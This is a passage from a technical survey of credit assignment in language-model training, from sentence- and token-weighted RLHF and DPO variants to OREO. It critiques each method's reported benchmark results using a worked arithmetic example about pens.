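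They also found that 3.5% of the spans were distracting, meaning that hiding them made the answer more likely, and that 76% of these came from wrong responses. They take this as a sign that redundant reasoning is associated with failure. But about 83% of all the spans came from wrong responses, so distracting spans made up, if anything, a slightly larger share of the spans in correct responses.

The method brought no benefit in programming, where plain DAPO's best checkpoint passed 54.2% of the tests on MBPP+ and the masking version's best passed 53.7%. The patterns that select spans match arithmetic, and a program's correctness rarely depends on one final value. Padding in the middle of a text is also unusual input for a language model, so part of any fall in probability may come from the padding itself instead of the lost information.

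### From sentences to tokens

Chat responses have no final answer to check, so a reward model scores them. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that splitting this noisy score directly among tokens can make training less stable. People judge whether a claim is right or a refusal is appropriate, and these judgements are about sentences more than words. The method therefore divides the score among sentences, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

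To find out how much a sentence matters, the method replaces it with several alternatives and records how the reward model's score changes. A regression relates these changes to differences in the sentence's meaning, as its embedding represents it. A bargaining formula from game theory then turns the results into a positive utility $u_i$ for each sentence, and sentence $i$ receives

$$r_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}\,R(x,y)$$

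The formula maximises the sum of the logarithms of the utilities, which discourages leaving any sentence with almost no utility. Within a sentence, a small network assigns each token a positive share, and the shares add up to 1. S2T-RLHF uses the shares to scale the response's advantage in PPO and limits the adjustment. Because all the shares are positive, a good sentence in a poor response still gets some of the blame, though less if its share is small.

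Chen and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B with a 2-billion-parameter reward model on a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Judged by GPT-4o-mini, S2T-RLHF won 53.0% of comparisons with standard PPO and lost 36.5%, and the rest were ties. Its lead over SCAR, which splits the score among tokens by their estimated marginal contributions, was smaller. Judged by a larger reward model, S2T-RLHF won 45.8% of comparisons with SCAR and lost 44.1%. Most of the extra computation comes from generating and scoring the alternative sentences.

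The evidence that sentences are the right unit is mixed. In stress tests with higher learning rates, a token-only version was more prone to early instability than a sentence-only one, as Chen and colleagues had predicted. But in the main experiment, the token-only version ended with the higher reward. It also came closer to the full method when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, losing by 7 points while the sentence-only version lost by 19. The order of the two was reversed under the larger reward model. The full method also moved furthest from the reference policy, so some of its lead may come from stronger optimisation of the reward rather than from better credit assignment.

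## Preference losses that weight steps or tokens

Training on fixed preference pairs can use finer credit too. The usual way to add it is to multiply each token's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a weight $\omega_t$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\sum_t \omega^w_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^w_t \mid s^w_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^w_t \mid s^w_t)} - \beta\sum_t \omega^l_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^l_t \mid s^l_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^l_t \mid s^l_t)}$$

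If we hold the weights constant when taking the gradient, a token's coefficient is $+\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\omega^w_t$ in the chosen response and $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\omega^l_t$ in the rejected one. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting a token's weight to 0 removes it from the loss. DPO-BMC and GAW-PO also fit this form.

The weights in these methods are never negative, so they can reduce the penalty on a correct token in a rejected response, but they can't turn that penalty into a reward unless the same token also appears in the chosen response after the same text.

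Giving each position a different weight also breaks a step in the derivation of DPO, because the scaling factors no longer cancel between the two responses and leave an offset. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *TGDPO* that dropping this offset doesn't change which updates improve the fit to a pair. Their proof covers only one pair at a time. Across a dataset, the offset affects how much each pair counts, so dropping it can change the optimum.

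### Pairs that share a correct opening

*Step-DPO* (Lai et al., 2024) trains on single steps. People or GPT-4 find the incorrect step in a wrong response. The text before that step becomes part of the prompt, and the loss compares the incorrect step with a correct alternative. In the pens example, the prompt would include "4 × 3 = 12", the chosen step would be "20 − 12 = 8" and the rejected step would be "20 − 12 = 6". The correct division "6 / 2 = 3" isn't part of the pair, so it gets no penalty.

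The step labels give the training algorithm the location of the error, which a check of the final answer doesn't provide. A fair comparison would therefore also train ordinary DPO on pairs built with those labels.

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Step-Controlled DPO*, build such pairs without step labels. They start from a solution with the correct final answer, keep its first few steps and have the model regenerate the rest at a higher sampling temperature. The temperature starts at 1.1 and rises by 0.05 with each step, up to 1.4, because a high temperature from the start produced garbled text. The first continuation with a wrong final answer becomes the rejected response. They train on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones.

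The method assumes the shared opening is correct. Lu and colleagues checked 369 steps in 87 solutions with correct final answers and found errors in only two steps. But a wrong final answer doesn't show that the first new step was wrong. If the new continuation of the pens response were "20 − 12 = 8. 8 / 2 = 3", the error would be in the second new step.

Step-Controlled DPO applies the loss only after the opening shared by the two responses. This doesn't change the gradient, because the shared opening cancels in ordinary DPO, so any benefit must come from the pairs themselves. As in ordinary DPO, everything after the branching point in the rejected response gets the same penalty.

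Lu and colleagues compared their method with DPO trained on about the same number of pairs.

| Starting model | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, Step-Controlled DPO | MATH, DPO | MATH, Step-Controlled DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, tuned on GPT-4 solutions | 79.0% | 80.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% |
| MetaMath-Mistral 7B | 81.4% | 81.7% | 29.0% | 29.3% |
| MathCoder-Mistral 7B | 78.3% | 80.4% | 41.1% | 43.3% |
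| InternLM2 20B | 88.2% | 88.5% | 57.5% | 58.1% |

The gains are consistent but small, between 0.3 and 2.2 points. For MathCoder-Mistral, DPO did better with fewer pairs (79.2% and 42.9%), and the gains over that result are only 1.2 and 0.4 points. Lu and colleagues report that the method isn't very effective for solutions written entirely as code.

### Sampling to find the decisive step

Setlur and colleagues (2024) use Monte Carlo value estimates from sampled continuations to locate bad steps without labels from people or a stronger model. They argue that DPO on pairs of single steps amounts to advantage-weighted reinforcement learning.

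The argument takes a shared opening $s$ and two possible next steps, $a$ and $a'$. Suppose the label prefers $a$ with probability $\sigma(A(s,a) - A(s,a'))$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with advantages in place of rewards. By the same derivation as for whole responses, the best policy is then

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

Advantage-weighted reinforcement learning samples steps from the reference policy and trains on each with weight $\exp(A/\beta)$. The same distribution maximises this objective.

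The equivalence applies to the optimum and requires labels that are random in this way. After "4 × 3 = 12", the correct subtraction leads to a value of 0.9 and the incorrect one to 0.1, so the label should favour the correct subtraction only 69% of the time. If the better step always wins, the loss has no finite optimum and keeps widening the gap between the two steps' log-probabilities. A step that is better by 0.01 also gets the same label as one that is better by 0.8. The pairs must also cover every step the reference policy might write. The advantages are defined for one policy, so they become outdated as training changes the model.

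#### Critical tokens

In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) took 100 wrong responses by Llama 3 8B to GSM8K problems and 100 to MATH problems, and sampled 64 continuations after every token. They call a token critical if it is the first from which no continuation succeeds and if fewer than 5% succeed from any later token.

All the MATH responses and 99 of the GSM8K responses contained a critical token. The definition almost guarantees this, since no continuation can succeed once a response has ended with a wrong answer. When the model was made to write a different token at the critical point, about 30% of single attempts succeeded, and with 64 attempts per problem, it solved over 90% of the problems at least once. In one response, the critical token was "owed", and replacing it with a word such as "paid" made a correct answer much more likely.

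The critical token differed from the error that a person would mark in 65% of the GSM8K responses and 87% of the MATH responses. On MATH, it came before the marked error 56 times and after it 31 times. An early critical token may commit the policy to a plan that later leads to an error.

In the pens example, the critical token comes after the error. One in ten continuations still succeeds after "20 − 12 = 6", so the mistaken "6" isn't critical. The critical token is somewhere in "6 / 2 = 3", where the arithmetic is correct. The definition finds where the solution can no longer recover, which can be later than where it lost most of its chance of success, as measured by the advantage.

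Finding critical tokens by sampling takes an average of about 580,000 extra tokens per response on GSM8K and 7.6 million on MATH, which is far too many to generate for every response in a training set.

### Comparing two models or two prompts

To avoid this sampling, Lin and colleagues train one model on correct responses and another on incorrect ones, and compare the probabilities they give each token. If these probabilities are $P_+$ and $P_-$, the weight on a token in the rejected response, at the setting they used, is

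$$\omega^l_t = 1 - q_t, \qquad q_t = \frac{1}{Z_t}\cdot\frac{P_+(a_t \mid s_t)^2}{P_-(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $Z_t$ makes $q_t$ sum to 1 over the vocabulary. Tokens in the chosen response keep a weight of 1. This method is called cDPO.

Suppose that after "20 − 12 =" the first model gives "8" a probability of 0.9 and "6" a probability of 0.1, while the second gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Then $q_t$ for "6" is 0.008 and its weight is 0.99. If both models give "3" a probability of 0.99 after "6 / 2 =", the weight of "3" is 0.01. In this example, cDPO penalises the incorrect "6" much more heavily than the correct "3".

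But if the two models agree about every possible next token, $q_t$ is the probability they assign to the token. A harmless opening word that both models assign a probability of 10% therefore gets a weight of 0.9. The weight partly measures how unpredictable a token is, whether or not it contributed to the error.

As with GAW-PO, the shared opening no longer cancels, and its tokens become more likely. This may help explain why chosen responses became more likely under cDPO and less likely under DPO in the researchers' training runs. RPO, which adds a fine-tuning loss on the chosen response to DPO, also made chosen responses more likely. The table gives the average accuracy of all three methods when trained from the base versions of Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeekMath 7B.

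| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 67.0% | 30.1% |
| DPO | 70.5% | 29.4% |
| RPO | 75.4% | 32.3% |
| cDPO | 77.2% | 33.4% |

RPO achieved almost three-quarters of cDPO's improvement over DPO on both benchmarks without token weights. cDPO's remaining lead of one to two points may not come entirely from finding the right tokens. cDPO used twice the learning rate, and the comparison doesn't include a version with the same reduced weight on every rejected token. In the GAW-PO experiments, such a control was enough to prevent DPO's collapse at a low $\beta$.

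Lin and colleagues estimate that on GSM8K their method needs 0.002% of the computation that sampling needs. They count a pass over a whole response the same as a pass that generates one token, and they leave out the 64 responses per problem that they sampled to train the two models, so the true saving is smaller, though still large.

#### Better and worse rewrites

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, use a single model with two prompts. One prompt contains the response and asks for a better version, and the other asks for a worse version. The reference policy then gives each token of the original response a probability under both prompts. With $p_+$ for the "better" prompt and $p_-$ for the "worse" one, their formula for the token's reward simplifies to

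$$\hat r_t = \frac{p_+}{p_+ + p_-} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Zhou and colleagues add these rewards to the DPO loss as a separate regularisation term, scaled by a strength $\alpha$ and by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the ordinary DPO margin. The gradient of the total loss is the same as if each token were weighted, with coefficient $\beta\,\sigma(-m)(1+\alpha \hat r_t)$ in the chosen response and $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)(1-\alpha \hat r_t)$ in the rejected one. They tried values of $\alpha$ up to 0.5, and the rewards lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so the effective weights lie between 0.75 and 1.25.

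TGDPO puts weights of the same form, $1+\alpha\hat r_t$ and $1-\alpha\hat r_t$, directly into the loss. Zhu and colleagues take $\hat r_t$ from the implicit rewards of a DPO model that they train first. A token with a positive reward in a rejected response still has a negative coefficient, though one smaller in magnitude, whereas the paper says that the token would become more likely. The exception is again the shared opening, where the two coefficients add up to $2\alpha\hat r_t\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, so a token becomes more likely if its reward is positive and less likely if it is negative.

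The table shows the result of applying each method to the pens pair with the shared opening, at the start of training and with $\beta = 0.1$. For T-REG, we assume probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 for "6" under the two prompts and equal probabilities for the other tokens. For TGDPO, we assume implicit rewards of 0, −0.2 and −0.1. Both methods use $\alpha = 0.5$.

| Method | "12" (both responses combined) | "6" | "3" |
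|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Step-DPO | 0 | −0.05 | Not in the pair |
| Step-Controlled DPO | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| cDPO | +0.05 | −0.05 | Almost 0 |
| T-REG | 0 | −0.058 | −0.05 |
| TGDPO | 0 | −0.055 | −0.053 |

T-REG and TGDPO change DPO's credit only slightly, and the sound division still gets almost the full penalty.

T-REG and TGDPO nevertheless improved on DPO in chat. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, T-REG raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 47.0% to 50.8% and the win rate on Arena-Hard from 35.9% to 40.3%. With Gemma 2 9B, the gains were only 1.4 and 1.6 points. Across four combinations of model and preference labels, TGDPO gained 1.7 to 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.2 to 4.3 on Arena-Hard. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers out of 10, its score fell from 8.2 to 7.9 in one of the four combinations.

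Neither paper shows that the weights fall on the right tokens. Zhou and colleagues give three examples in which T-REG's token rewards have the right sign and DPO's don't, but say they know of no benchmark for testing this systematically. When they replaced the rewards from the two prompts with those of a DPO model, the result on AlpacaEval 2 barely changed (49.8%), but the result on Arena-Hard fell to 36.9%.

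Zhu and colleagues found that TGDPO's results hardly depended on which DPO model supplied the rewards. The two DPO models scored 34.8% and 41.7% on AlpacaEval 2, but the TGDPO models trained with their rewards scored 42.8% and 43.9%. Changing $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 2 also made little difference to the results, although the training loss fell faster at higher values. Zhu and colleagues see this as robustness, but we would also expect it if the exact placement of the weights mattered little.

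### Weights from the model's own attention

When a language model processes a token, attention determines how much it draws on each earlier token. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, use this as a measure of importance. Their method, AttentionPO, works as follows:

1. The reference policy sees both responses, without the preference label, and judges which is better with a single token, "A" or "B".
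2. The researchers record how much attention that verdict token pays to each response token in the last layer, averaged over the layer's attention heads.
3. They repeat this with the responses in the opposite order and average the results.
4. They scale the weights so that they average 1 within each response. The first token gets a weight of exactly 1, because models pay it a lot of attention whatever it is.

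This needs two extra forward passes per pair and no additional model. The weights vary much more across tokens than those of T-REG or TGDPO. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, the most heavily weighted token in a chosen response received on average about 9% of the total attention. Responses averaged 357 tokens, so this token had more than 30 times the weight it would have in DPO.

The tokens with the highest average weights were mostly words such as "Yes", "No", "True" and "False", and parts of negations such as "doesn". These words may well influence a judge's verdict, but they don't necessarily cause errors. In the pens response, a judge that compares final answers would probably attend to "3", so AttentionPO would penalise this result of a correct division more than the incorrect subtraction.

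Huang and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3 8B, a base model with basic fine-tuning and the official Instruct model. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length.

| Benchmark | Base, DPO | Base, AttentionPO | Instruct, DPO | Instruct, AttentionPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 22.9% | 21.6% | 49.0% | 60.8% |
| MT-Bench | 6.54 | 6.52 | 6.73 | 7.19 |
| Arena-Hard | 38.5% | 49.7% | 54.0% | 52.1% |

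The large gains came on different benchmarks for the two models, and AttentionPO was slightly worse than DPO in three of the six comparisons. On the Instruct model, attention from the last layer worked best, but the first layer also did better than the middle ones. First-layer attention can reflect only which tokens occur and where, because the model hasn't yet combined information from different positions, so it can't indicate whether a statement is correct. This makes it less likely that the method works by locating errors.

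### Weights that change during training

TGDPO and AttentionPO fix their weights before training. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) argue in *Se-DPO* that such weights become outdated. They tracked the size of each token's implicit reward, $|\hat r_t|$, during an ordinary DPO run and compared the top 20% of tokens early and late in training. Only 56% of the tokens were in both groups. For the weights that Se-DPO learned, the overlap was 33.6%, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

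Se-DPO therefore recalculates the weights at every step. The theory treats each implicit reward as a noisy measurement of a true reward $r^*_t$ with noise variance $\sigma_t^2$. Minimising the noise in the margin, $\sum_t \omega_t^2\sigma_t^2$, while keeping the total signal $\sum_t \omega_t |r^*_t|$ fixed, gives

$$\omega_t \propto \frac{|r^*_t|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

Neither quantity is directly observable, so Zhao and colleagues estimate the first with $|\hat r_t|$ and the second with the entropy of the reference policy, which measures how uncertain that policy is about the next token. A small network turns these two numbers into a weight, and the weights in each response average 1. All weights stay at 1 for the first 4% of training because the implicit rewards are still close to zero.

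The formula gives more weight to tokens whose probability has already changed a lot in training. If early updates lower the probability of "3" more than that of "6" in the failed pens response, "3" gets the larger weight and its probability then falls even faster. Se-DPO can therefore reinforce DPO's initial split of credit, even when it is wrong. The small network is also trained on the preference loss, so it can lower the loss without improving the policy by giving more weight to tokens that already separate the two responses.

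Zhao and colleagues describe a higher weight as a looser KL penalty on that token, while Huang and colleagues describe it as a stricter one. The derivation in *Se-DPO* supports the stricter reading. It expresses a token's reward as its log-ratio times its own KL coefficient $\beta_t$, so a larger multiplier in the loss should mean a larger $\beta_t$. The loss that Zhao and colleagues use has the inverse relation.

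The results below are for Llama 3 8B Instruct, with preference labels from the reward model ArmoRM. AlpacaEval 2 figures are raw win rates.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| Se-DPO, weights frozen after the first 4% | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 |
| TGDPO | 42.5% | 40.5% | 7.9 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

Freezing the weights removed most of the gain, which Zhao and colleagues take as evidence that credit has to change with the policy. But they froze the weights when the implicit rewards had barely developed. TGDPO takes its fixed weights from a finished DPO run, so it is a stronger comparison. Se-DPO led TGDPO by 8.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 2.8 on Arena-Hard. On Llama 3.2 3B, where Se-DPO trained only a small set of added parameters, it trailed TGDPO on AlpacaEval 2 (34.2% to 35.8%) and led on Arena-Hard.

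The scores for DPO and TGDPO are identical to those in Zhu and colleagues' paper, so Zhao and colleagues probably didn't rerun these methods. Small differences in set-up could therefore account for part of the lead. The fall on MT-Bench from 8.2 to 6.9 is large. Zhao and colleagues point out that MT-Bench scores are absolute grades while the other two benchmarks compare pairs of answers, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

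### A KL constraint at every token

Despite its name, token-level direct preference optimisation (TDPO), which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2024, doesn't weight tokens by their share of the blame. It adds a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy at each position in a response:

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\right)$$

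Ordinary DPO uses only the probabilities of the tokens that appear in the two responses, whereas this sum compares the probabilities of every possible next token at each position. It is a "forward" KL divergence, with the reference policy first, so it is large when the policy assigns low probability to tokens that are likely under the reference policy.

The measure doesn't depend on whether a change is an improvement. After "20 − 12 =", it rises when the policy moves probability from "6" to "8", and it would also rise if the policy moved probability from "8" to "6". It can limit drift, but it doesn't show which token caused the wrong answer.

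The available comparisons of TDPO with DPO come from researchers who used TDPO as a baseline for their own methods. In Lin and colleagues' maths experiments, where both methods started from the same fine-tuned models, TDPO averaged 71.7% on GSM8K and 30.8% on MATH500, slightly ahead of DPO's 71.3% and 30.5%. In chat, Zhou and colleagues found that both versions of TDPO scored worse than DPO on every measure, even after a hyperparameter search. In Huang and colleagues' tests with Llama 3 8B Instruct, TDPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 37.7%, compared with 49.0% for DPO.

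## What credit assignment means for long reasoning chains

In the VinePPO experiments, most reasoning steps barely changed the chance of success. If the same is true of longer chains, response-level credit should become less efficient as responses grow, because the few tokens that affect the outcome get the same coefficient as a growing number that barely affect it.

### How the noise grows with length

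Suppose a response has $T$ positions, and at each one the policy chooses between two tokens with equal probability. The reward is 1 if the policy chooses correctly at one particular position and 0 otherwise, so with a baseline of 0.5 every token has a coefficient of +0.5 or −0.5.

If each choice depends on a separate logit, the gradient of the chosen token's log-probability is also +0.5 or −0.5. At the decisive position, the two signs always combine to favour the correct token, and each response adds 0.25 in that direction. At every other position, the product is +0.25 or −0.25 at random and averages zero. After averaging over $N$ responses, the signal and the total noise compare as follows:

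$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} = \frac{0.25}{0.25\sqrt{(T-1)/N}} = \sqrt{\frac{N}{T-1}}$$

The signal matches the noise after 499 responses if $T$ is 500, and after 19,999 responses if $T$ is 20,000. The longer length therefore requires about 40 times as many responses to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio. With exact token-level credit, the irrelevant positions would have a coefficient of zero, and one response would be enough at either length.

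This calculation assumes that the irrelevant choices are independent. In a real model, all tokens share the same weights, and a response may repeat a phrase or keep to one style throughout. If all the irrelevant gradients pointed the same way, the number of samples needed would grow with $T^2$ instead of $T$. Predictable tokens reduce the number needed. A token with a probability of 0.99 contributes only about 4% as much variance as a 50/50 choice, so the relevant length is closer to the number of uncertain choices than to the number of tokens.

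### What the outcomes could reveal

The 40-fold increase comes from the way the policy gradient uses the rewards, which contain enough information to find the decisive position much sooner. In the same example, an irrelevant choice agrees with the reward half of the time by chance. A learner could keep a list of the positions that had always agreed so far, and each new response would remove about half of the irrelevant ones. The learner would need about 10 responses to find the decisive position among 500, and about 15 to find it among 20,000.

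Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reach a related conclusion in a much more general setting. They prove that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from feedback on each step, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. They argue that if outcome feedback does worse in practice, the algorithms are probably the cause.

The theorem's polynomial factor can still be large for long chains. A factor of $T$ is 40 times greater at 20,000 tokens than at 500, and a factor of $T^2$ is 1,600 times greater. The theorem also assumes that the training data cover the relevant states and steps well, which is hard to achieve when there are so many possible responses.

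According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a verifier (a model that judges whether a solution is correct) needs more training examples with only final answers than with step labels, by a factor that grows as $n/\ln n$ for a chain of $n$ steps. The formula gives 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100, but these figures are only indicative because the growth rate leaves out a constant factor. The rate is compatible with the theorem of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, since $n/\ln n$ grows more slowly than $n$.

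Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also prove that when a learner can sample continuations or consult a verifier, the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward model. This supports the approach of VinePPO and Math-Shepherd, which score steps from outcomes without human graders.

### How long the chains are

DeepSeek's own report, cited by Zhang, gives a figure of 23,000 tokens for DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2025, which is 46 times the length of a grade-school solution. Agents, which alternate between writing and acting on an environment such as a website or a code repository, produce much longer records. Zhang gives a typical range of 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. In one reported set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software problems, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, or roughly 2,000 tokens per turn. Part of that total is probably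 text returned by tools, which receives no credit because the policy didn't write it.

Finer credit is more valuable in longer chains but also harder to estimate. Without the changes in VC-PPO, PPO collapsed on competition maths, which showed that token-level credit from a poor value model can be worse than no token-level credit.

### Mistakes in successful responses

A long chain may contain a mistake and its correction. Suppose the policy writes "20 − 12 = 6" in the pens problem, then notices the error and reaches the right answer. If the correction brings the chance of success to 0.9, the credit compares as follows.

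| Step | True advantage | Response-level credit |
|---|---|---|
| "4 × 3 = 12" | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| "20 − 12 = 6" | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| "No, 20 − 12 = 8" | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| "8 / 2 = 4" | +0.1 | +0.4 |

Response-level credit reinforces the mistake as strongly as the correction. Online training offsets this, because nine in ten continuations of the mistake fail and push its probability down. In DPO, if the rejected response makes the same mistake after the same opening and never corrects it, the mistake cancels out of the loss, and the correction is the first text that DPO reinforces. If the rejected response is worded differently from the start, DPO makes the mistake more likely along with everything else in the chosen response.

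An outcome reward doesn't penalise the extra tokens used to correct an error, so even perfect credit assignment does little to discourage errors that the policy reliably corrects.

#### Right answers from wrong steps

Now suppose the policy writes "20 − 12 = 6" and then "6 / 2 = 4". The final answer is correct, so the response gets the full reward. Response-level credit assigns +0.4 to the false division, but the division's true advantage is +0.9, because it raises the chance of a correct final answer from 0.1 to 1. More accurate credit would therefore reinforce this error more than twice as strongly. This happens because the reward depends only on the final answer, and correcting it requires information about the steps, such as the error labels in Step-DPO.

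Few studies have measured how often solutions with correct answers contain wrong steps. Lu and colleagues found very few wrong steps in the solutions they checked for Step-Controlled DPO, but their sample was small, and the rate could be quite different for harder problems or for answers that are easy to guess.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) gives indirect evidence that faulty solutions with right answers do some harm. It trained reward models on three kinds of label: a check of the final answer, a large model's verdict on the whole solution, and the large model's verdicts on individual steps. Each reward model was then tested on picking the best of 500 solutions to a problem. Step verdicts worked best, but whole-solution verdicts were also noticeably better than final-answer checks. Both of those give one judgement per solution, so finer credit assignment can't explain the difference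 between them. The paper describes false positives, meaning faulty solutions that reach the right answer, as the main weakness of final-answer checks, though it says the MATH dataset arguably overstates the problem.

### One objective at three levels of detail

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) provides the cleanest test of finer credit assignment on fixed data. Its method, OREO (offline reasoning optimisation), trains a policy and a value model on unpaired responses marked right or wrong. The paper tests the same objective with credit assigned to each token, each step and each whole response.

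OREO is based on the soft Bellman equation. For an optimal policy, the value of a state equals the final reward minus the log-ratio terms of all the tokens that follow. OREO measures how far the current models are from satisfying this condition:

$$c_t = R - \beta \sum_{i \ge t} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i \mid s_i)} - V_\phi(s_t)$$

Both models are trained to reduce the square of $c_t$ at every token. In the policy's loss, the gradient passes only through token $t$'s own log-ratio, so that token's coefficient is proportional to $c_t$. An additional KL term stabilises training. DPO's derivation uses the same condition only at the first token, where it covers the whole response.

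At the start of training the log-ratios are zero, so $c_t$ is $R - V_\phi(s_t)$, which is PPO's advantage at $\lambda = 1$ without a KL penalty. With exact values, the three steps of the failed pens response get −0.6, −0.7 and −0.1. The response-level version uses $c_0$ for every token, so all three get −0.6. If the responses come from the starting policy, the two versions begin with the same expected gradient, except that only the token-level version divides by length. Token-level credit should then help mainly by reducing noise.

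#### Results on maths and household tasks

The researchers sampled 10 responses per problem for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 16 for DeepSeekMath 7B. DPO trained on correct and incorrect samples, and rejection sampling only on correct ones. They also trained MiniCPM-2B on ALFWorld, a text simulation in which an agent does household tasks. The table gives accuracy on the maths datasets and success rates in ALFWorld rooms that the agent had and hadn't seen in training.

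| Method | Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | Qwen 1.5B, MATH | DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | ALFWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 73.5% | 47.5% | 82.9% | 46.8% | 67.2% | 62.9% |
| Rejection sampling | 74.9% | 50.3% | 83.6% | 47.2% | 68.7% | 79.3% |
| DPO | 74.4% | 49.2% | 82.4% | 47.2% | 69.4% | 64.3% |
| OREO | 77.3% | 52.5% | 85.9% | 49.2% | 79.1% | 80.7% |

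OREO did best in every column. On maths, it scored about two points higher than the next-best method. Its largest lead was in unseen rooms, where it completed about 13 more of the 134 tasks than DPO. In seen rooms, it completed two more of the 140 tasks than rejection sampling.

Wang and colleagues attribute DPO's weak results to its need for pairs and its lack of credit assignment. Their test of KTO, a variant of DPO that doesn't need pairs, suggests that pairing wasn't the main problem, because KTO did no better overall. Coarse credit can't be the whole explanation either, because rejection sampling also gives every token of a response the same coefficient, yet it equalled or beat DPO in all four maths comparisons. The settings also differed, with OREO's learning rate ten times DPO's.

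Comparing OREO's own versions avoids most of these differences. On maths, the response-level version did worse than the token-level one. The step-level version did about as well as the token-level one and slightly better on GSM8K, which the researchers attribute to errors in the value model at individual positions. They chose the strength of the KL term separately for each version because the losses have different scales.

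This is good evidence that finer credit can help on fixed data, but the comparison covers only a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with solutions far shorter than those of current reasoning models. It can't confirm the noise calculation's prediction that the benefit grows with length.

#### Explicit and implicit values

OREO gives two estimates of a step's advantage, the change in the value model's prediction and the sum of the policy's implicit rewards over the step. These estimates should agree once the soft Bellman equation holds at every token.

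In the published examples, the value model distinguished correct from incorrect steps more clearly than the policy's implicit rewards did. After the incorrect step "Betty now has \$50 + \$30 = \$80", the value model's prediction fell from 0.816 to 0.385. The implicit rewards also favoured the correct alternative, but by a much smaller amount. In a harder MATH example, only the value model scored the correct step higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy is less expressive because it must score every possible next token from one hidden vector, while the value model processes the text with the candidate token included.

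Another possible explanation is the scale of the implicit rewards. OREO used $\beta = 0.03$, so for the implicit reward to fall by 0.431, the policy would have to make the step about 1.7 million times less likely than the reference policy does. The value model can learn a fall of that size from outcomes alone, without the policy changing that much.

These are only case studies, but search provides broader evidence that the value model learned something useful. At each step, the search sampled seven continuations of each of seven partial solutions and kept the seven with the highest predicted values. Compared with always taking the most likely token, this raised accuracy by a relative 11.4% on GSM8K and 17.9% on a 500-problem subset of MATH. The researchers didn't run the same search with implicit values, so the results don't show which estimate is better.

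#### Tests by another group

*Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested OREO in online training. It also tested DRO, a response-level method with much the same objective, which gives a second comparison of fine and coarse credit.

Choi and colleagues' version of OREO used one value per reasoning step on maths, where it matched or beat DRO in nine of ten comparisons with a single answer per problem. Many of these differences amounted to only one or two problems. On all three text-generation tasks, where it used one value per token, it scored below DRO with both models. Choi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the difficulty of training a value model that is accurate for every token.

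OREO also trailed GRPO in seven of the ten maths comparisons. However, GRPO learned from a group of responses per prompt and OREO from only one, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of credit assignment.

The same paper introduces GN-IVO, which has no value model. It cuts a group of responses at a random point and raises the probability of the text before the cut in high-reward responses. In five of six text-generation comparisons, it did better than a version that always used whole responses. But the published algorithm takes one gradient step per batch, and that step gives every token before the cut in a response the same coefficient. Early tokens fall before the cut more often, so they get more weight on average. The improvement may therefore come from emphasising early tokens, since the method doesn't yet separate good tokens from bad ones within a response.

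### Why comparing PPO with DPO doesn't isolate credit

Studies that compare PPO with DPO usually favour PPO, and its token-level credit is one possible reason. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that PPO did better in all their experiments, from dialogue to programming competitions. However, their explanation concerns responses that the preference data don't cover, not token-level credit.

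Their example has three possible responses. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third, and the dataset contains one pair, which prefers the first to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second response has zero probability. A policy that produces the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimises the loss. PPO can't reach that policy, because its KL penalty rules out a response that the reference policy never produces.

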